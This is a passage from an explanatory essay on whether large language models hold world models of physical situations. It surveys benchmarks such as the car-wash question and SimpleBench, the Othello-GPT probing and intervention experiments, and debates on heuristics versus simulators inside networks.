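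The models received the scene as a table of coordinates, so they could not misread a picture. One objection is that imagining a structure from a table is also hard. Princeton AI accepts this as partly fair, but replies that the models could build easy structures of up to nine cubes from the same kind of table.

Tests with images carry the opposite risk. *PhyBlock* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2025) tested 21 models on pictures of block structures. Average planning scores fell by more than half from the easiest level to the hardest. But a common error was to misjudge a block's angle, so the models may have misread the picture. The odd-one-out test on xcorr mixed text and images, because the people in it had judged photographs while GPT-4 had only the objects' names.

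### Walking to the car wash

In February 2026 a much simpler question spread on social media. You want to wash your car, and the car wash is 50 metres away. Should you walk or drive? You have to drive, since the car needs to be there, but all four chatbots in the original post recommended walking. *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a follow-up by the company Opper AI, which asked 53 models the question repeatedly and found that only five consistently answered correctly.

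A single model's success rate can vary widely depending on the rest of the prompt. In *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, Jo (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 the question on its own 20 times, with the distance set at 100 metres, and the model failed every time. When the prompt told it to state the situation and the task before answering, it succeeded 85% of the time. In a follow-up, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered correctly 100 times out of 100 with the same instruction. When the instruction was placed inside a longer prompt of the kind companies use in their products, the success rate was between 0% and 30%.

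A model may answer "drive" simply because it favours driving, without accounting for the need to have the car at the destination. Li and colleagues tested for this by varying the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres, which should make no difference if a model accounts for that need. In all seven models they tested this way, the preference for walking weakened with distance much as it did for a trip to a coffee shop, though it started lower. Six of the seven recommended walking at short distances and switched to driving somewhere between 200 metres and three kilometres. The seventh always chose driving, but its preference for driving still grew with distance, and it only slightly favoured walking even to a coffee shop 10 metres away.

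They also wrote 100 pairs of everyday questions in which a small change, usually of a word or two, reverses the right answer. For example, you can walk to the car wash if you are going to buy a gift card rather than wash your car. Ten models, in their July 2026 versions, answered every question seven times. Claude Opus 4.6 was almost always right when the hidden condition applied, but when the condition was absent, the model answered as if it were present 18% of the time. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored highest, at 94% across both kinds of question, and GPT-5.4 scored about 80%. The human raters scored 93%, but this figure is inflated because the team had kept only questions on which the raters largely agreed. Questions like the original, where an object has to be brought along, remained the hardest. When asked whether to walk across the street to have new tyres put on the car, the models chose driving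 only 46% of the time on average.

Models did much worse in another test, *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026). The researchers wrote 1,145 requests that are impossible to carry out, such as moving water with a slotted spoon, and added numbers that invite a calculation. Claude Opus 4.7, the best of 12 models, spotted the problem and declined in 55% of cases, and GPT-5.5 did so in 46%. But the researchers rewrote their requests until a strong model failed them, and kept only the ones it failed. The results show that many such traps exist, but not how often models go wrong in ordinary use. They are consistent with some models coming close to people on the paired questions.

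### Scores from autumn 2026

The newest scores are from SimpleBench, a set of more than 200 text-only multiple-choice questions about space, time, social situations and verbal traps. Epoch AI's *SimpleBench* explains that the questions were meant to be fairly easy for people but not for the models of the time. Nine people averaged 83.7%. OpenAI's o1-preview scored 41.7%, and by November 2025 the leader was Gemini 3 Pro with 76.4%. The project's page, still titled *Where Everyday Human Reasoning Still Surpasses Frontier Models*, lists Claude Fable at 81.9%, just short of the human average.

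That title is now out of date. Tabbit's *SimpleBench* (2026), a copy of the leaderboard from 8 September, lists Claude Fable 5.1 at 86.6% and GPT-6 Astra Pro at 86.5%. These scores don't establish superhuman performance, because the nine people answered only 25 questions each, and an average from 225 answers has a margin of error of about five points either way. The best models and ordinary people are roughly level on these questions, only some of which concern the physical world. Nobody seems to have published results for these newer models on INTUIT or the Princeton blocks, so it is unknown whether they would suggest turning the bottom cube.

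## World models in theory and inside the network

Test scores show how often a language model is right about physical objects, but not how it reaches its answers. A model that predicts what the objects would do and a model that applies rules of thumb could get the same score. Most people would say only the first has a world model.

Quanta Magazine's *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* (2025) traces the idea of a world model to the psychologist Kenneth Craik, who suggested in 1943 that an organism with a "small-scale model" of reality in its head could try out alternatives before acting. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) points out that researchers still don't agree on a definition. In *LLMs and World Models, Part 1* (2025), Melanie Mitchell, who devised the pudding version of the puzzle, describes world models as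 compressed models that capture causes and yield predictions, so a large collection of statistical associations wouldn't qualify.

### From a look-up table to a simulator

Mitchell thinks it helps to ask which questions people can answer with a model. She presents a spectrum of four kinds of model, proposed by Jacob Andreas of MIT, and illustrates it with the solar system. The spectrum also works for the stacking puzzle.

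| Kind of model | Solar system | Stacking puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| Look-up table | Stored answers to a fixed list of questions | The answer to this exact puzzle and no other |
| Map | Which planet is closest to the Sun | Which objects are wide, fragile or likely to roll |
| Orrery (a mechanical model with moving planets) | Where the planets will be tomorrow | What is on top after each step, and what has to come off before you can reach the book |
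| Simulator | How Earth's orbit would change if the Sun were 5% heavier | Whether the pile would fall if you took away an egg |

The Microsoft researchers made up their question to rule out a look-up table. GPT-4's answer clearly drew on something like a map, since it treated the eggs as fragile and the book as flat. It also kept five layers in order, as an orrery would, but that is easy when each object goes on top of the last, and nothing in the answer required a simulator.

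Mitchell adds that a map is useful only to someone who can read it. A list of which objects are flat or fragile doesn't contain a stacking order, so some other part of the network would have to work one out. She says that what plays this role, in brains or machines, is "still ill-understood".

The claim that people have a mental simulator is also a hypothesis. *Discovering High Level Patterns from Simulation Traces* (2026) describes the idea that we judge everyday physics with an approximate "intuitive physics engine", which quickly predicts what would happen if something were different.

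### How rules of thumb could produce the answer

Suppose GPT-4 had only three heuristics: flat things go low, pointed things go on top, and nine things make a three-by-three square. These would put the book at the bottom, the nail at the top and the eggs in a grid. But they would also put the laptop under the eggs, because it is flat. To get GPT-4's order, with the laptop on top of the eggs, you need one more rule, such as that a board on several short supports makes a table. GPT-4 could then produce the whole order without calculating a load or predicting a fall.

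This doesn't show that GPT-4 worked that way. The model also needed some skill to set aside the common advice not to put heavy things on fragile ones. But either a set of heuristics or a simulator could have produced the published answer, so telling them apart requires questions to which they would give different answers.

One such question is what happens if you take away some eggs. Removing the middle egg, or even the whole middle row, should make little difference, because the laptop still has a row of eggs on either side. If you remove an outer row instead, the laptop's centre of mass is directly above the edge of its support, and a nudge to the bottle could tip it. A rule like "fewer eggs, less stable" gives the same answer whichever row you remove.

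You could also ask what happens if you tilt the book or boil the eggs. On a tilted book, eggs lying across the slope would probably roll away before the nail fell over, while eggs pointing down the slope would mostly stay put, so a good answer has to mention which way they point. Boiling hardly changes the eggs' shape, so the pile should wobble about as much as before and make less mess when it falls. A rule that associates "boiled" with "firm" would wrongly predict a sturdier pile.

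Nobody seems to have asked the 2022 version of GPT-4 these questions. One right answer wouldn't settle much, since a large enough collection of heuristics could include one about boiled eggs. But the more new objects and changes a model handled correctly, the less likely it would be to have a separate rule for each.

GPT-4's explanations are a poor guide to which process it used. Its mistaken reason for why the nail would stay put looks like a misapplied rule, but *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* points out that a system can have an internal representation of the world without being able to write down the theory behind it. People who can ride a bicycle often can't explain the physics of it either.

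### Does predicting text require a model of the world?

In a statement that Mitchell quotes, OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever calls text "a projection of the world" and says that a network trained to predict it accurately learns a compressed, abstract and usable representation of the world and the people in it. The argument is that what people write depends on the world, so a network that represents the world will predict their writing better. Sutskever's view is close to Bubeck's hypothesis about GPT-4.

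Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, and Subbarao Kambhampati, whose group ran the Blocksworld tests, attribute the success of LLMs largely to "approximate retrieval", in which a model finds memorised text similar to what it needs and adapts it. LeCun and the philosopher Jacob Browning wrote that a system trained only on language "will never approximate human intelligence", however long the training lasts. According to Quanta Magazine, LeCun thinks world models require an entirely new network design.

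Sutskever's argument establishes less than he claims. A world model would help with prediction, but so would a huge number of heuristics, and training rewards whatever works. The retrieval view has trouble explaining why recent models can solve disguised planning problems almost as often as the same problems in their ordinary form. Stretching "approximate" to cover this result makes it unclear what the view rules out. The claim about language alone also matters less than it did, because Google DeepMind and OpenAI are adding video and 3D simulations to their training data in the hope that a world model will form.

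Researchers were already split before GPT-4 appeared over whether a model trained only on text could understand language. In a 2022 survey of specialists in language processing, which Mitchell also cites, about half agreed that it could in some non-trivial sense.

### Why the process matters

Grzankowski, a philosopher at Birkbeck in London, responded directly to the Sparks paper in *Real Sparks of Artificial Intelligence and the Importance of Inner Interpretability* (2024). He objected to how Bubeck's team used tests inspired by research on people and animals.

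When a crow bends a piece of straw to get food out of a bottle, we have reasons beyond its behaviour to call this intelligent. Evolutionary biology and studies of brains tell us that crows resemble us internally in relevant ways, and children even more so, so the best explanation of their success is a process like our own. We have no such background knowledge about GPT-4, which learned from vast amounts of internet text and has no brain. A test that works for children may therefore not work for an LLM. Grzankowski accepts that a machine could be intelligent in an alien way, but thinks that showing this would require different tests.

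The stacking puzzle isn't a standard test for children, but the argument still applies. If an adult suggested laying the eggs in a grid, we would assume they were drawing on years of handling eggs and books, whereas GPT-4 had only text about them.

Grzankowski also argues that intelligence depends on how a system produces its answers. His best example is Clever Hans, a horse that tapped out the answers to sums with its hoof. Investigators found that Hans couldn't do arithmetic and answered correctly only when the questioner knew the answer, because he was picking up on people's unintended cues.

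Hans is also a slightly awkward example for Grzankowski, who admits that investigators exposed the horse by experimenting on his behaviour. They put blinkers on him and brought in questioners who didn't know the answers. Well-designed behavioural tests can therefore reveal a lot about the underlying process, and the questions about removing eggs are tests of this kind.

Still, we can look inside a neural network to see how it produces an answer. Grzankowski describes a study of GPT-2 Small, an early and much smaller relative of GPT-4, completing a sentence about a shopping trip. The sentence names John and Mary, then names John again as the person giving someone milk, and stops just before the recipient's name. The network correctly adds "Mary". The researchers traced this to a mechanism that finds the names, drops any that occur twice and outputs the remaining one. This is clearly a heuristic,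 because it involves nothing about giving or milk.

Grzankowski argues that a system counts as intelligent only if it uses its internal symbols because of what they stand for. Following the philosopher Fred Dretske, he gives the example of an animal with a brain state that reliably occurs when there is fruit overhead. If the animal comes to reach upwards in response to that state, and does so because the state indicates fruit, then the state represents fruit. Grzankowski admits that this account is controversial, but he thinks a network trained on the board game Othello may meet the standard and that, if so, it shows "a real spark of intelligence".

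### A network that learned Othello

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. You therefore can't tell which moves are legal without working out the colours of the discs already on the board.

In The Gradient's *Do Large Language Models learn world models or just surface statistics?* (2023), Kenneth Li describes how he and his colleagues trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move from lists of moves such as "E3, D3, C4". The model trained on 20 million games of random legal moves, according to Mitchell's *LLMs and World Models, Part 2* (2025). The training data included no description of the board, the two players or the way discs change colour. After training, only 0.01%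 of the model's moves were illegal, compared with 93.29% before. Othello has far too many possible games for memorisation to explain the low error rate.

The team then looked for a representation of the board inside the network, using 64 probes, one for each square. Each probe was a small classifier trained to tell from the network's internal activity whether its square was black, white or empty. The probes were wrong 26.2% of the time on an untrained network but only 1.7% of the time on the trained one.

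Mitchell was not convinced at first. Li's probes were small neural networks, because simpler linear probes, which can only add up weighted signals, had not worked well. If Othello-GPT merely stored the list of moves, a probe this powerful might itself learn to work out the board from the list, so the probe's success would not show that Othello-GPT represented the board.

Neel Nanda and colleagues soon answered this objection. They trained linear probes to classify each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty" instead of by colour, and the probes were right 99.5% of the time. The network had been recording whether each disc belonged to the player whose turn it was. Mitchell and collaborators tried to disprove the result and failed.

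A probe can also find information that a network never uses, so Li's team intervened to test whether Othello-GPT used what the probes had found. Partway through a calculation, they altered the network's activity to represent, for example, a white disc instead of a black one. They then compared its predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The two differed by only 0.12 squares on average. The method worked equally well for boards that no sequence of moves could produce, for which the network can't have memorised any statistics. This is strong evidence that Othello-GPT represents the board and uses that representation to choose moves.

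### A bag of heuristics

The network's method for working out the board is less impressive. In 2024, students in a programme run by Nanda reported that Othello-GPT seemed to combine many small rules, each covering a few squares. In Mitchell's summary, one rule marks B4, C4 and D4 as "yours" when someone has just played A4 and there are already discs on B4 and C4. The rule doesn't depend on the discs' colours, so it will sometimes be wrong, but other rules usually outweigh its mistakes.

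The students called this a "bag of heuristics". Mitchell compares it to Ptolemy's astronomy, which predicted the planets' positions fairly well using circles that moved along other circles. Rules tied to particular squares would also be hard to transfer to a larger board. So Othello-GPT has a representation of the board and uses it, but builds it from many narrow rules. People debating world models often conflate these points.

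A patchwork can fail when conditions change. Quanta Magazine reports that researchers at Harvard and MIT trained a language model to give nearly perfect directions between any two points in Manhattan. When the researchers blocked 1% of the streets at random, the model's performance collapsed. A model with a consistent street map could have found a way around the closures.

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, however, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues found that Leela Chess Zero, a leading chess program, represents good future moves internally and relies on these representations in some positions. This is closer to trying out alternatives, as Craik imagined, but Leela only plays chess and is not an LLM.

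In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) repeated the Othello experiment with seven language models, including Llama 2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. After training on nearly 24 million games, every model made illegal moves less than 0.1% of the time. When the models had to produce two moves in a row, the error rate rose to between 2.8% and 6.2%. Earlier training on ordinary language often made the models worse at Othello.

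The pair also found that a simple mathematical transformation could line up one model's internal activity with another's, often very closely. They consider this much stronger evidence for a world model than the earlier studies provided. The match shows that the result isn't a quirk of one network. But networks trained on the same games could also share a bag of heuristics, so it doesn't settle how they work out the board.

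Mitchell concluded in 2025 that claims of abstract world models in LLMs were "not yet supported by strong evidence". She compared researchers' findings about words and places to maps, and LLMs' ability to track who is doing what in a story to an orrery. She knew of little evidence for anything like a detailed simulator. Test scores have risen a lot since then, but they can't overturn her conclusion on their own, because it concerns how models get their answers.

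Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, read the evidence more favourably. They point to a pattern of activity in Claude 3 Sonnet, a full-sized LLM, that responds to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in many languages and to pictures of it. When researchers amplified this pattern, the model brought up the bridge in answer to unrelated questions. Beckmann and Queloz also discuss networks that memorise their training examples for a long time, then suddenly start to get new ones right while becoming simpler inside. They conclude that LLMs have a form of understanding, but one radically unlike ours, because different mechanisms operate in parallel. Heuristics could therefore coexist with better mechanisms in the same model.

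### When a pattern counts as a world model

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, proposed a formal criterion. Let *w* be a state of the world, α the process that turns it into input for the network, and *f* the first part of the network's calculation. Let *g* be a simple probe and φ a simple description of the world. The network contains a world model if

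φ(*w*) = *g*(*f*(α(*w*))).

In other words, describing the world directly gives the same result as probing the network after it receives its input. For Othello, φ(*w*) is the state of the board. In practice, the two results need only match approximately.

This alone would be too easy to satisfy, so the criterion has further conditions. The world model is "learned" only if an equally simple probe could not find it in the input, and "emergent" only if such a probe could not find it in the output. It is "causal" if the network's output depends on it. A world model is "local" if it works only for some kinds of input, and the three researchers suspect this is the most we can hope for in a general-purpose system.

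For the stacking puzzle, φ(*w*) might record what rests on what and whether the pile will stand. But even a network that passed this test would only have a map, since Li, Viégas and Wattenberg deliberately leave simulation out. They also argue that perfect answers are not enough, because a program could play noughts and crosses perfectly from a look-up table. They accept that a network may combine a world model with heuristics, as Othello-GPT seems to.

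The condition about the input matters because counting which words occur together already gives a rough map of the world. In 2023 Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark used linear probes to recover the coordinates of places from the internal activations of LLMs. The result spread widely as evidence that LLMs had learned a map of the world, but the networks may have added little to what the word counts already provide.

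Altmeyer, Demetriou and colleagues (2024), in *Position: Stop Making Unscientific AGI Performance Claims*, made a similar point by experiment. They fed noisy coordinates, mixed with random numbers, into a small, untrained network. A linear probe on its activity still produced a rough but recognisable map of the world. The comparison is a little unfair, since Gurnee and Tegmark gave their models place names and not coordinates, but the experiment does show that a probe can recover a map from an untrained network.

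In its other main example, which is better, the team took a language model trained to classify statements by the US central bank and built a probe that predicted inflation from the model's activity. The probe gave higher predictions for sentences about rising prices, as it should, but also for sentences about rising numbers of birds, so it was apparently reacting to the wording. Similarly, a probe for unstable piles might respond to a sentence saying that a government is about to topple.

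Altmeyer and colleagues direct this warning at claims about general intelligence, not at research on how networks work internally. The Othello work holds up fairly well against it, because Li's team compared trained and untrained networks and then showed, by changing the network's internal representation of the board, that the network used that representation.

### Physical reasoning in full-sized models

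The most relevant new evidence comes from Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*. They studied six LLMs, ranging from 24 billion to 123 billion parameters, using 46 tasks covering language and formal, social and physical reasoning. Each task consisted of pairs of nearly identical prompts with different right answers. In one physical example, the scene is either a calm lake or ploughed earth, and the model has to complete a statement about whether it reflects or absorbs sunlight.

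For each task, the team identified the 0.1% of neurons (the network's basic units) that mattered most, then replaced their activity with that recorded on the other prompt in the pair. Doing this to neurons important to one physical task reduced accuracy on other physical tasks by 16.0% on average, but on other kinds of tasks by only 4.1%. The models' output was still grammatical, but its conclusions about the physical world were wrong.

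This is evidence against the idea that LLMs handle physical questions with general fluency alone. The much weaker GPT-2, which could not do the reasoning tasks, showed no such separation between kinds of reasoning, so shared vocabulary is unlikely to fully explain it. But the neurons involved in physical reasoning could implement a simulator or a collection of heuristics about lakes, soil and other materials, and the experiment wasn't designed to distinguish between the two.

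*Do VLAs Understand and Adapt to the Objects They Handle* (2026) examines robot models that turn images and instructions into movements. It tests which properties of objects, such as mass and fragility, the models still represent after robot training. These properties matter for stacking eggs, but the models are not LLMs that answer questions in text.

No published study seems to have looked inside a full-sized LLM while it worked on anything like the stacking puzzle. The Othello experiment suggests a method. Researchers could describe many piles to a model whose internals they can access, including pairs that differ only in which row of eggs is missing, and train a probe to predict from the model's internal activity which piles will stand. They could test the probe on sentences about toppling governments to check that it tracks physical stability rather than words like "topple". They could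 then alter the model's activity so that it represents a stable pile as unstable. If the model responded by moving the bottle or adding an egg, it would be using a representation of stability, not just repeating advice about flat and pointed objects.
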